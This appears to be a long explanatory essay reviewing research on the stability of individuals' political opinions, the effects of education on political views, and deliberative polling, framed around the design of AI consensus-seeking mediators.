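If vague questions are the problem, averaging people's answers to several questions should help, because the errors will partly cancel. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The more questions they included, the more stable people's positions appeared, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

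A small calculation shows why. Let V be the variance of people's true positions, which measures how widely they differ, and let E be the variance of the random error in a single answer. If nobody's true position changes, the correlation between two interviews that each average k questions is:

r = V / (V + E/k)

Suppose V is 1 and E is 1.5. With one question, the correlation is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, which is typical of Converse's panel. Averaging five questions shrinks the error to 0.3 and raises the correlation to 1 / 1.3 = 0.77. With ten questions, the correlation is 0.87, even though people's opinions are equally stable in all three cases.

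The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same position and that their errors are independent. Real surveys don't fully meet these assumptions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, used a panel that asked Americans in 1972 and 1976 about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The average correlation between the two years' answers was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61 for all four combined. Under the formula's assumptions, combining four questions should have raised it to 0.75. Either the questions measured somewhat different things, or some people's positions had actually changed between the surveys.

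A more basic problem, which Freeder and colleagues also raise, is that averaging reduces random error whatever its source. Ansolabehere's *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* lists inattentive respondents, vague concepts and confusing wording as sources of error. If Anna's answers vary because she is undecided, averaging will smooth them just as well as if the questions were badly written. So a high correlation after averaging does not show that the questions were at fault.

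A stable general leaning doesn't help much with specific decisions, which are usually what an AI mediator has to find agreement on. Someone may lean steadily towards more government involvement in the economy and still waver over a particular tax.

### People who see both sides

Zaller and Feldman's theory is that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, which could explain why answers change without assuming that either people's opinions or the questions are vague. They tested the idea in a 1987 survey. Their paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), describes Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild had interviewed at length. Sartori could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought that most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry about "welfare cheats" who refused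 to work. He had opinions and understood the question, but his answer depended on which of the two thoughts he had in mind.

The survey covered 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. It asked about a guaranteed standard of living, aid to black Americans, and the level of government services. Interviewers asked half of the sample to say what each question brought to mind before answering it, and the other half to answer first and then say what they had been thinking. People in the first half made about four relevant comments per issue, and even the least informed usually made one or two, which makes it unlikely that most of them had no thoughts about the issues. Roughly 30% to 40% made conflicting comments in a single interview, and about two-thirds did across the two interviews.

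Asking people to talk may have made them more ambivalent. Their answers were also more stable than survey answers usually are. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to the discussion and the short gap between interviews. But the comments still show that people can easily think of reasons against their own position.

This explanation can produce Converse's numbers without assuming that anyone guesses. Suppose three-quarters of the considerations in each person's mind support one side, and each person answers with whichever comes up first. The chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, or 12.5 people in 20. Half of those who switched would switch back if asked a third time, because each answer is a fresh draw from the same mixture. Converse's test for random answers cannot distinguish a population made up of people who answer at random and people whose opinions never change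 from one in which everybody leans one way but sometimes gives the opposite answer.

If a person is guessing, her answer doesn't show what she thinks, so a mediator can sensibly give her information or leave her out. Someone like Sartori has views, but his answer expresses only part of them. Asking for his reasons as well as his position may bring out the rest.

### Knowing which positions go together

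Freeder and colleagues found a way to test whether people's answers change because the questions are vague or because people are unsure of their opinions. Vague questions should affect everyone's answers, but if people are unsure, those who know more about politics should give steadier answers. Earlier researchers had tried this test with quizzes of general political knowledge and got mixed results. In the panel from 1972 and 1976, the correlation between answers in the two years was only slightly higher for the most knowledgeable fifth of respondents (0.67) than for the least knowledgeable fifth (0.57).

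Freeder and colleagues thought the quizzes measured the wrong thing. Converse had written about knowing "what goes with what", meaning which policy positions belong to the left and which to the right. A person can name the vice-president without knowing which party wants the government to guarantee jobs. So they used surveys that had asked people to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same scales. They checked whether each person placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the other in both interviews.

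Among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four economic issues, the correlation between their own positions in 1972 and 1976 was 0.88. Among people who got none right, it was 0.36. Both figures come from averages of four questions, which should have removed much of the error from wording. The pattern also held in later American and British panels. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it than if she did not. This comparison within individuals rules out the possibility that the knowledgeable group just filled in surveys more carefully.

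Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. In Britain, the proportion fell from about 60% in the mid-1990s to about 40% by the end of the decade, as the parties moved closer together. Their evidence is stronger than the earlier evidence on either side, but it does not show that people answer at random. A correlation of 0.36 is weak but well above zero, and even people who did not know the parties' positions had moderately stable views on issues such as abortion.

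Freeder and colleagues found that knowledge of the parties' positions went with stable opinions mainly among people who agreed with their own party, which makes stability weaker evidence of independent thought. Some of these people probably cared about the issue first and chose a party to match. Others may have learned their party's position and adopted it, and the researchers do not claim to know how many. A supporter of compulsory voting who is only repeating her party's policy will give the same answer every year until the party changes that policy. She will have no policy to repeat on issues where the parties have taken no clear position.

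### Does a change of answer last?

All of this research measures consistency, or how often people give the same answer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of what happens after someone gives a new answer. In the active updating model, the new answer becomes the person's baseline, and later events change it from there. In the settled dispositions model, her baseline is fixed, so events may push her away from it for a while, but she returns.

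Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. Kiley and Vaisey predict a person's third answer, y₃, from her first two:

E(y₃) = a + φ × b × y₂ + (1 − φ) × b × y₁

- a is a constant that is the same for everyone.
- b measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. It is near 1 if people are consistent and near 0 if they answer at random.
- φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer.

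Suppose Anna answers 2 on a five-point scale and later answers 4, and that a is 0 and b is 1. If she has updated her opinion, her latest answer best predicts her next one, so φ is 1 and the prediction is 4. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally informative about her baseline, so φ is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of Americans between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, or about 40%, there was no sign of updating. For most of the rest, updating was weak. Most φ values fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which would put the prediction for Anna between 3 and 3.2.

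One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have given their new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as having changed their minds for good.

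The true number is probably about twice that. If 37 people changed for good, and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total who repeated it would also be 147. The same correction would double Kiley and Vaisey's other estimates, which put lasting change below 1% of the sample for most questions and never above 5%. Even doubled, these estimates are much smaller than the share of people who changed their answer at some point.

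In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same survey using all three answers, where the earlier method only tried to predict the last. They counted each question in each panel as a separate case. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and the active updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Only newspaper reading, having a gun at home and how often people went to a bar favoured active updating in all three panels. None of these is an opinion. A gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, but a new view of taxation has no physical object to keep it in place.

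### Settled does not mean unchanging

Vaisey and Kiley warn that people with settled dispositions may still change their answers often, because a settled disposition is a baseline to which answers return, and answers may vary a great deal around it. Kiley and Vaisey found that views on abortion were both settled and consistent, but answers to questions about racial stereotypes were so erratic that a person's answers in one interview were almost no help in predicting their answers in the next. Those answers also showed little lasting change, but only because people had hardly any steady views to change.

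Their findings therefore fit Zaller and Feldman's theory quite well. Someone with a fixed mixture of considerations has a settled disposition in this sense, even if her answer changes from one interview to the next. If Anna says "in favour" in March and "against" in September, her September answer is not a much better guide than her March answer to what she will say next year.

A "settled" baseline can still change. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed signs of updating during years when leading politicians changed their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch showed the most updating of all, but only in the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews. People were then judging a different president, so their answers could change even if their standards stayed the same.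 Similarly, an opinion about "the government's voting bill" could change if the government rewrote the bill.

Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, 22 had a clear age pattern, and in most of these the change was concentrated in younger adults. People showed no updating after the age of 30 in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Some questions showed the opposite pattern, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children. Older people were more likely to change their minds for good about this, perhaps because it had become a practical question for them.

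Some of the method's limits make opinions look more stable than they are. Errors in recording or interpreting answers are indistinguishable from temporary changes of mind, so they pull φ towards 0.5. If the whole population moves one point in the same direction, the shift changes the constant a but not φ. A person who sincerely changes her mind between the first two interviews, and sincerely changes it back before the third, also looks as if she had never moved. The interviews also span only four years, a short part of an adult life.

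### Longer panels

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) uses six panels, some lasting decades, from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The 428 measures cover many kinds of attitudes and values. Lersch models each person's path over the years as a straight line with its own starting point and slope, plus temporary fluctuations around it. A flat line represents a settled disposition, while a slope in either direction represents lasting change that is more gradual than in the active updating model.

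The sloping lines fitted better for 297 of the 428 measures, and settled dispositions for 112. The other 19 were inconclusive, and none favoured active updating. Lersch concluded that people do change persistently as they move through life. This appears to contradict Kiley and Vaisey, but the changes were small. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in Lersch's data moved by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is less than a tenth of a point. With an average this small, a few people may have moved a long way, but most cannot have.

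Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, think the two sides were arguing over the wrong question. With enough people and enough years, a researcher will find some lasting change on almost anything. They wanted to know how much of it there is compared with the differences that already separate people. They took 609 questions from seven panels in the same five countries and divided the variation in the answers into three parts:

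- V(D) is the part that comes from lasting differences between people.
- V(C) is the part that comes from steady change within people during the panel.
- The remainder is temporary fluctuation and measurement error.

They then calculated the share of the systematic variation that comes from change:

ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

The median ω, the share of systematic variation that comes from change, was about 9.4% across the 609 questions, and the highest was 26%. For example, if 63% of the variation in answers to a question comes from lasting differences, 6.5% from change and 30.5% from fluctuation and error, ω is 0.065 / 0.695, or about 9.4%. Questions with high values tended to be about things that had changed, such as a party, a leader or the respondent's finances. Questions about gender roles, civil liberties and religious identity had very low values. A revised version of *Quantifying the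 Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, with 610 questions, also found that lasting change is common but explains little of the systematic variation.

The value of ω depends on how long the panel runs. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, the estimates of ω for the same questions usually fell, which suggests that small changes add up. Their model also assumes that people change at a steady rate, so it would describe a sudden conversion poorly and would treat a change that lasted two years and then faded as mostly fluctuation.

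For most questions, temporary fluctuation and error made up 22% to 37% of the total variation, and lasting change made up 3% to 8%. When a person's answer differs from last year's, the difference is therefore much more likely to be noise than a lasting change of opinion. A consensus statement based on one answer from each person is more likely to misrepresent people because their answers were unusual that day than because their views change over the next few years.

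These panels can't show how people would respond to a serious attempt to change their minds. Most respondents never spend an afternoon with good information and people who disagree with them, so their answers may have stayed the same only because nothing pushed them to change. The questions are also mostly about old and familiar subjects, so the evidence for settled opinions is strongest on the kind of issue that a new consultation is least likely to cover. When Polis users in Taiwan voted on rules for Uber, for example, few of them can have had a long-held opinion to return to.

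### Steady groups, unsteady members

A group's overall opinion can be much more stable than the opinions of the people in it. Researchers distinguish net change, the shift in the group's total, from gross change, the share of people who moved in any direction. Converse's panel had a great deal of gross change and hardly any net change, because switches in opposite directions almost canceled out.

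Suppose 700 people out of 1,000 have fixed opinions on compulsory voting and the other 300 answer by tossing a coin. If 490 of the 700 are in favour, and about 150 of the coin-tossers say they are too, a survey finds about 64% support. When the same people are asked again next year, about half of the coin-tossers will give a different answer, so about 15% of all respondents will have changed their answer. But about 150 of the coin-tossers will again say they are in favour, so total support will still be close to 64%.

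In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that the public as a whole holds real and sensible opinions on policy, and changes them when new information arrives. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper observed in 2012 that researchers who study the public as a whole tend to find opinion stable, while those who study individuals tend to find it changeable. Both findings can be right, since the two groups measure different things and often study different issues in different settings.

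The coin-tossers' answers still affect the result even when they cancel each other out. Support was 70% among the 700 people with fixed opinions, and the coin-tossers lowered overall support to 64%, though in a group this large they are very unlikely to reverse the majority.

Public opinion can also shift while individual opinions stay the same. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Such changes can happen partly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Suppose 1.5% of the adult population is replaced each year, and that 30% of those who leave support a policy but 70% of those who arrive do. Support will rise by 0.6 points a year, or six points in a decade, without anyone changing their mind. Kiley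 and Vaisey think that support for legal marijuana grew mainly in this way, whereas many individuals changed their views on gay marriage. A slow drift in the polls is therefore weak evidence that people consulted ten years ago would now answer differently. A sharp shift is stronger evidence, because generational replacement is too slow to cause one.

The reassuring result depends on people's errors being independent. If a misleading news story makes all 300 undecided people say "against", support drops from 64% to 49% and the majority disappears, even though nobody with a fixed opinion has changed their mind. Asking a million people would not help if the story reached the same proportion of them. In the survey about communist reporters, the earlier question had a similar effect because it made everybody think of fair exchange at once.

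Lack of information can also push many people's opinions in the same direction. In 1996 the political scientist Larry Bartels studied six American presidential elections and estimated how people would have voted if they had been as well informed as the best-informed voters with similar backgrounds. Many of the uninformed voters' errors cancelled out in the national result, as random errors would, but presidents seeking re-election, or their parties' candidates, still did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus later used a similar method on opinions about policy and again found that the errors did not fully cancel out. Both sets of estimates assume that informed and uninformed people of the same background differ only in what they know.

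When a consensus-seeking system collects opinions that people formed separately, random errors in those opinions can cancel out. But if the system shows everyone the same summary or draft, and the wording favours one side, it may push many of them in the same direction. Adding more participants will not reduce that effect.

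## Does education change political opinions?

Panel surveys mostly follow adults whose lives stay much the same. Education takes up years of a person's youth, and people with degrees hold different political opinions from people without them. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* reports the American gap for 2026, from a survey of 5,511 adults. Counting people who only lean towards a party, college graduates favoured the Democrats over the Republicans by 55% to 39%, while people without degrees favoured the Republicans by 45% to 43%.

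The political gap between people with and without degrees can change much faster than people's education does. Among people without degrees, the Republican lead in Pew's surveys fell from ten points in 2025 to two in 2026. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) reports a similar fall in votes for the House of Representatives, from 13 points in 2024 to two in 2026, although the two polls used different methods. Among white voters, the pattern has reversed. *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that white graduates consistently supported Republicans before the 2010s and now lean clearly Democratic. White voters without degrees went from an even split around 2000 to two-to-one Republican by 2016. So the size of the gap depends partly on what the parties offer, whatever effect education itself has.

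### People differ before they enrol

Graduates and non-graduates would differ politically even if education had no effect, provided that different kinds of people went to college. Suppose half of 1,000 school-leavers are liberal, and 60% of the liberals go to college but only 40% of the others. The college group then contains 300 liberals and 200 others, and the rest contains 200 liberals and 300 others. If nobody ever changes their mind, this selection will make 60% of graduates liberal, compared with 40% of non-graduates. MIDEM's *More educated more pro immigration* (2025) notes that some scholars and policymakers have recommended wider access to education as a way to reduce hostility to immigrants, because more educated people tend to be less hostile. Wider access would not reduce hostility if that correlation came only from selection.

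Statistical controls only partly solve the problem. Researchers can compare people whose parents had similar jobs, but they cannot measure everything that affects whether a teenager goes to university. They can also control for too much. Marshall (2015), in *Education and Voting Conservative*, points out that income is partly a result of education, so comparing graduates and non-graduates with equal incomes removes some of the effect being measured.

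The best-known early study followed the same people over time. In 1935 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began measuring the attitudes of students at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont, when they arrived and again shortly before they graduated. Most came from wealthy, conservative families. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of the first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of those in their last two years. Researchers went back to the women in the 1960s and set out to interview about 400 of them again in the 1980s. Most had stayed liberal for half a century.

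This is strong evidence that the change lasted, but weaker evidence that the college caused it. Newcomb compared his students with students at Skidmore and Williams, and the researchers in the 1960s compared the graduates with their sisters and sisters-in-law. But the women had not been assigned to Bennington at random, and a new, experimental college may have attracted students who were ready to break with their parents. Many of the women also later married men and made friends who shared their politics, which helped them keep their opinions.

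*Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) used two British household surveys covering 1994 to 2020 to compare siblings, who have much the same upbringing. If university makes people liberal, a sibling with a degree should be more liberal than one without. Simon concluded that the link between education and political values is "largely spurious" and arises mainly because people from homes that encourage certain values are more likely to enrol.

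That conclusion may go too far. A student who persuades her brother of her new opinions narrows the difference between them, which could hide a real effect of education. Times Higher Education mentions another British analysis, by Ralph Scott, which used data from a study that follows people from birth and found that a degree reduces authoritarian attitudes. Selection clearly explains a large part of the gap in Britain, but these two analyses don't settle whether it explains nearly all of it.

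### Exam results and school-leaving laws

Comparing students who barely pass an exam with those who barely fail comes closer to an experiment. In Romania, students have to pass a national exam, the baccalaureate, to enter university. Students just above and just below the pass mark are almost alike, but only those who pass can go. *Impact of university attendance on partisanship* (2022) uses this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, and reports that attending university made Romanians' views more liberal.

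Apfeld, Coman and colleagues applied the same design to cultural questions such as abortion, capital punishment, gender and religion in *Higher Education and Cultural Liberalism* (2023). John Gerring, one of the researchers, said in The Daily Texan's *Your wacky uncle may be right* (2022) that university had made people more culturally liberal but less inclined to support government redistribution. It had also made them more likely to attend religious services, which is unexpected if university simply moves people to the left. These results apply only to students near the pass mark, and those who would have passed easily might respond differently to university.

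School-leaving laws reach a different group, the teenagers who would otherwise have left. Britain raised the leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and almost half of all pupils stayed longer as a result. Marshall used surveys taken after general elections between 1974 and 2010 to compare people born just early enough to escape the reform with people born just too late. His main comparison covers 11,068 people, with an average age of 56. Those subject to the new law had 0.38 more years of schooling on average, and were 4.4 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative. If the law affected their votes only by keeping them in school, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of a whole extra year on the people who stayed because of it:

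4.4 / 0.38 ≈ 11.6 percentage points

The estimate's margin of error runs from about 1 point to about 23, so its direction is more certain than its size. Marshall also found that the extra schooling made people more opposed to higher taxes and welfare spending, but did not make them more conservative or liberal on other subjects.

Longer schooling seems to have made people more liberal on immigration. *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes* (Cavaille and Marshall, 2018) studied six schooling reforms in Denmark, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. An extra year of secondary school substantially reduced the chance that people would oppose immigration, believe that it erodes a country's quality of life, or feel close to a far-right party. This effect is an average across the reforms and may have been weaker in Britain, so it is compatible with Marshall's failure to find more liberal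 social attitudes there.

### American studies that disagree

Marshall (2018), in *The Anti-Democrat Diploma*, used changes in American school dropout laws. States raised the dropout age at different times, so he could compare age groups within a state that changed its law with the same age groups in states that did not. In surveys from around the 2000, 2004 and 2008 presidential elections, each additional completed grade of high school lowered support for the Democrats by about 15 points among people whom the laws had kept in school. Again, economic views changed, but opinions on abortion and gun control did not.

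Firoozi (2025), in *Education and Partisanship*, found the opposite. In Florida and California, children born just before a cutoff date start school a year earlier than children born just after it, and so have completed more schooling by the time they may legally leave. Firoozi compared more than 5 million registered voters born within ten weeks of the cutoffs. Voters born just before a cutoff were 0.28 to 0.50 percentage points less likely to register as Republicans. Voter records do not include schooling, but earlier research suggests that such cutoffs add at most 0.2 years on average. If they add 0.2 years, the difference amounts to a fall of 1.4 to 2.5 points for each extra year of schooling. Children born just before a cutoff are also the youngest in their class, which might affect them in other ways.

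Firoozi also studied about 250,000 applicants to the University of California, which gave preference to students in the top 4% of their school. Each expected year at a highly selective university reduced Republican registration by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Most students admitted through this preference would otherwise have attended a less selective college, so the figure mainly reflects the effect of attending a more selective college rather than of attending college at all. Many who were no longer Republicans registered without a party rather than as Democrats.

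Marshall and Firoozi may disagree because they measured people's politics in different periods. Marshall's surveys end in 2008, and Firoozi's voter records run from 2012 to 2024, by which time white graduates were leaving the Republicans. If school makes people more liberal about immigration and more conservative about tax, as the European and Romanian results suggest, their votes will depend on which issue the parties are fighting over. Firoozi gives a similar explanation for why students from richer families left the Republicans without joining the Democrats. A change in issues cannot be the whole answer, because Marshall found no liberal effect that conservative views on tax could have outweighed. Age does not explain the disagreement. Marshall's effect is largest in middle age, when people earn most, but Firoozi's also lasts until at least 50.

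The same year of schooling can therefore have opposite effects on party support at different times. Opinions on specific questions, such as the right level of tax, show more clearly what education changed, and they are closer to what an AI mediator asks people about.

### Income, friends or knowledge

Whether a deliberation tool could change opinions as education does depends on how education changes them. Marshall argues that it does so by raising income. Earlier British studies estimated that an extra year of school raises wages by 5% to 15%, and people who earn more tend to lose more from redistribution. Voters with more schooling adopted the Conservative Party's views on tax but not its other policies, which suggests that they did not first become Conservatives and then copy the party's positions.

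He also found that the 1947 reform raised Conservative voting by 4.9 points among people under 60 but by only 0.6 points among older people, many of whom had stopped working. This difference could be due to chance, given the wide margins of error, so the evidence from economic opinions is more convincing. LSE's *The liberalising effect of university study is overstated* describes an opposite version of the income explanation, in which graduates' distinctive attitudes come from having a more secure position in life.

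A tool cannot reproduce a change of this kind. Suppose Anna earns £25,000 and supports a tax on incomes above £50,000. A promotion might turn her against it, but an hour of discussion would not change her salary. Although the tool can show her what the tax would cost her today, it would be wrong to treat the opinion she might hold if she were richer as the one she would reach by thinking harder.

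Firoozi thinks friends and classmates matter more than income. The effects he found were largest among people born after 2002, who had barely begun to earn. In his survey of 1,105 applicants, students named friends and family as bigger influences on their politics than professors, and their opinions tracked their friends' more closely than their families'. The survey alone proves little, because people choose friends partly for agreeing with them, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

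Peers can also move students to the right. Mendelberg, McCabe and Thal, in *College Socialization and the Economic Views of Affluent Americans*, used a large panel of students to show that time on a mainly affluent campus moves people towards conservative economic views. The effect was concentrated on campuses where making money was the norm and among students most involved in social life. The economic opinions of a student's year group also had an effect, partly independent of its members' wealth.

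Whether an AI mediator could reproduce the influence of peers depends on how peers change each other's opinions. If classmates persuade each other by giving reasons, a mediator can pass on those reasons. If a student adopts her classmates' opinions because she wants to belong, the change depends on her being around people whose approval she cares about and whom she will see again. Participants in the Habermas Machine write alone and never meet. That may protect them from pressure to conform, but it also removes much of what seems to have made college influential.

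For people who build deliberation tools, the most promising explanation is that education changes opinions through knowledge, because a tool can also supply facts and arguments. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organized discussion, provide briefing materials in the same hope that knowledge will affect opinions. Firoozi found little sign that teachers persuade students on purpose. Faculty at the University of California are more liberal than those at less selective colleges nearby, but they report less interest in shaping students' values. But their students were more likely than students with similar grades at those colleges to say that scientists agree about human-caused climate change and that violent crime had fallen. Some of the effect may therefore come from what students learn, whether or not anyone intended to change their politics.

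The content of lessons may also matter. *School subject choices in adolescence affect political party support* (Martin, 2026) links party support to the subjects people take at school, though subject choice also influences who their classmates are and what jobs they get later.

Marshall's American study also describes a less encouraging experiment, in which Donald Green and colleagues gave some high school pupils improved civics lessons. The pupils learned more about politics, but the knowledge soon faded and their support for civil liberties did not change. This is a narrow test, since civil liberties are a matter of values as much as facts, and learning about a particular policy could still change someone's opinion of it. But if years of teaching change opinions mostly through friends and pay, we should not expect a short briefing to have the same effects as a degree.

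### Lasting effects on settled adults

Large effects of education are compatible with the stable opinions found in adult panels. In the settled dispositions model, education can help set a person's baseline before the panel begins. Suppose an extra year of school at 15 moves Anna's position on immigration from 3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale and leaves it there. Researchers who interview her for a panel from age 40 to 44 will find answers scattered around 3.5 and no lasting change. The calculation by Edelmann and colleagues will count her half-point shift among the lasting differences between people, because it happened before the panel began.

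Newcomb's students were also young, and Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting changes of opinion were often concentrated among younger adults. Leaving home puts a student among new people at an age when she may have few political commitments. Afterwards, friends, a spouse and a career can sustain her new opinions, which is partly why many of the Bennington women kept theirs for fifty years.

An effect of education through income develops during adulthood instead, but it can still be too slow to detect in a panel survey. If the 4.4-point rise in Conservative voting after the British reform had built up evenly over 20 years of work, it would have added less than one point over a four-year panel, and random changes in people's answers would easily hide that.

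The people in these studies were mostly teenagers or in their early twenties, and the influence lasted for months or years and came with new friends and different jobs, so the studies don't measure how much a 50-year-old's opinions would change in one evening. Even with such long influence, an extra year at school changed the party registration of only about two people in a hundred in Firoozi's data. Party ties are unusually steady, so opinions on a new or unfamiliar policy could change more with much less influence.

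## How far do opinions move when people deliberate, and do they stay moved?

Researchers use deliberative polls to learn what happens when ordinary adults spend a few days studying a political question and discussing it with people who disagree, which panel surveys and studies of education don't show. They survey a random sample before and after participants receive balanced information, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, and organizers had used it in 160 projects around the world before a 2025 event in Pennsylvania, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025).

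### How a deliberative poll works

The procedure, as Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, runs as follows:

1. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal.
2. Researchers survey a random sample of the public before anyone in it has seen the materials.
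3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organizers assign them at random to small groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal view.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. The participants privately fill in the same questionnaire as before.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without seeing the materials or joining the discussions.

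The last questionnaire records people's considered opinions, meaning those they hold after good information and discussion. Unlike members of a citizens' jury, the participants don't try to agree on a recommendation, and nobody has to vote in front of the others. Researchers need the control group because many people change their answers without any discussion, and a big news story can change everyone's opinions at once.

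### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Another 844 voters formed the control group. The participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend. Beforehand and afterwards, they rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

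Fishkin and his colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. In each party, most of the remaining members who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme.

Some opinions moved a long way. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond, to spend on education or other essentials at 18, fell from 62% to 21%. The control group hardly changed. The table shows the average ratings for six of the polarized proposals before and after the weekend.

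| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Fund a bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
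| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Depolarization means that the gap between the average opinions of opposed groups narrows, which can happen without both groups moving towards the centre. Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees and came to oppose it more, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Both parties turned against the bonds. The gap widened slightly on the Green New Deal.

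Fishkin and colleagues found that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the change was statistically significant on 19. They count 20 proposals as depolarized when comparing with the control group, and later reports use this figure. The count drops to 19 without the trade agreement, where the narrowing was not significant but Republicans crossed over to the Democrats' side.

Among deliberators who started at 0 or 10, the gap narrowed on all 26 proposals. Some narrowing was inevitable, because people at the ends of the scale can only move inward, and random wavering alone would move some of them. But the same was true of people in the control group who started at 0 or 10, and the deliberators' gap narrowed significantly more than theirs on every proposal.

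The participants also came to like each other's parties more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group stayed about the same.

### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, as Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), reversing some ratings so that a higher number always meant a more conservative answer. The participants' average scores were:

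| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Over the weekend, people moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the overall score moved only 0.27 points to the left. By July 2020, most of this movement had faded. About 30% of the shift on immigration remained, and about 15% of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy, while the small shift on health care lasted almost in full. Overall, participants were still 0.09 points to the left of where they had started, but this difference appeared to vanish when the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.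 Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

This fits the settled dispositions model, in which people return to a personal baseline. It was a hard test, because the participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign and then a pandemic. We can't tell from the surveys whether they forgot the arguments they heard in Dallas or later heard stronger arguments for their old positions. Fishkin and his colleagues argue that reversion doesn't matter if the poll is meant to advise a government, but it does matter for anyone who hopes a weekend of discussion will permanently change how people think about policy.

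Yet the two groups differed greatly in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of the deliberators intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group, the figures were 44.6% and 40.8%, a gap of 3.8 points. This is puzzling because political scientists usually find votes harder to change than opinions about policy.

The researchers explain this as a "civic awakening". Deliberators followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their policy opinions were also more closely linked to their votes. A person could therefore return to her old opinions but take them more seriously when she voted.

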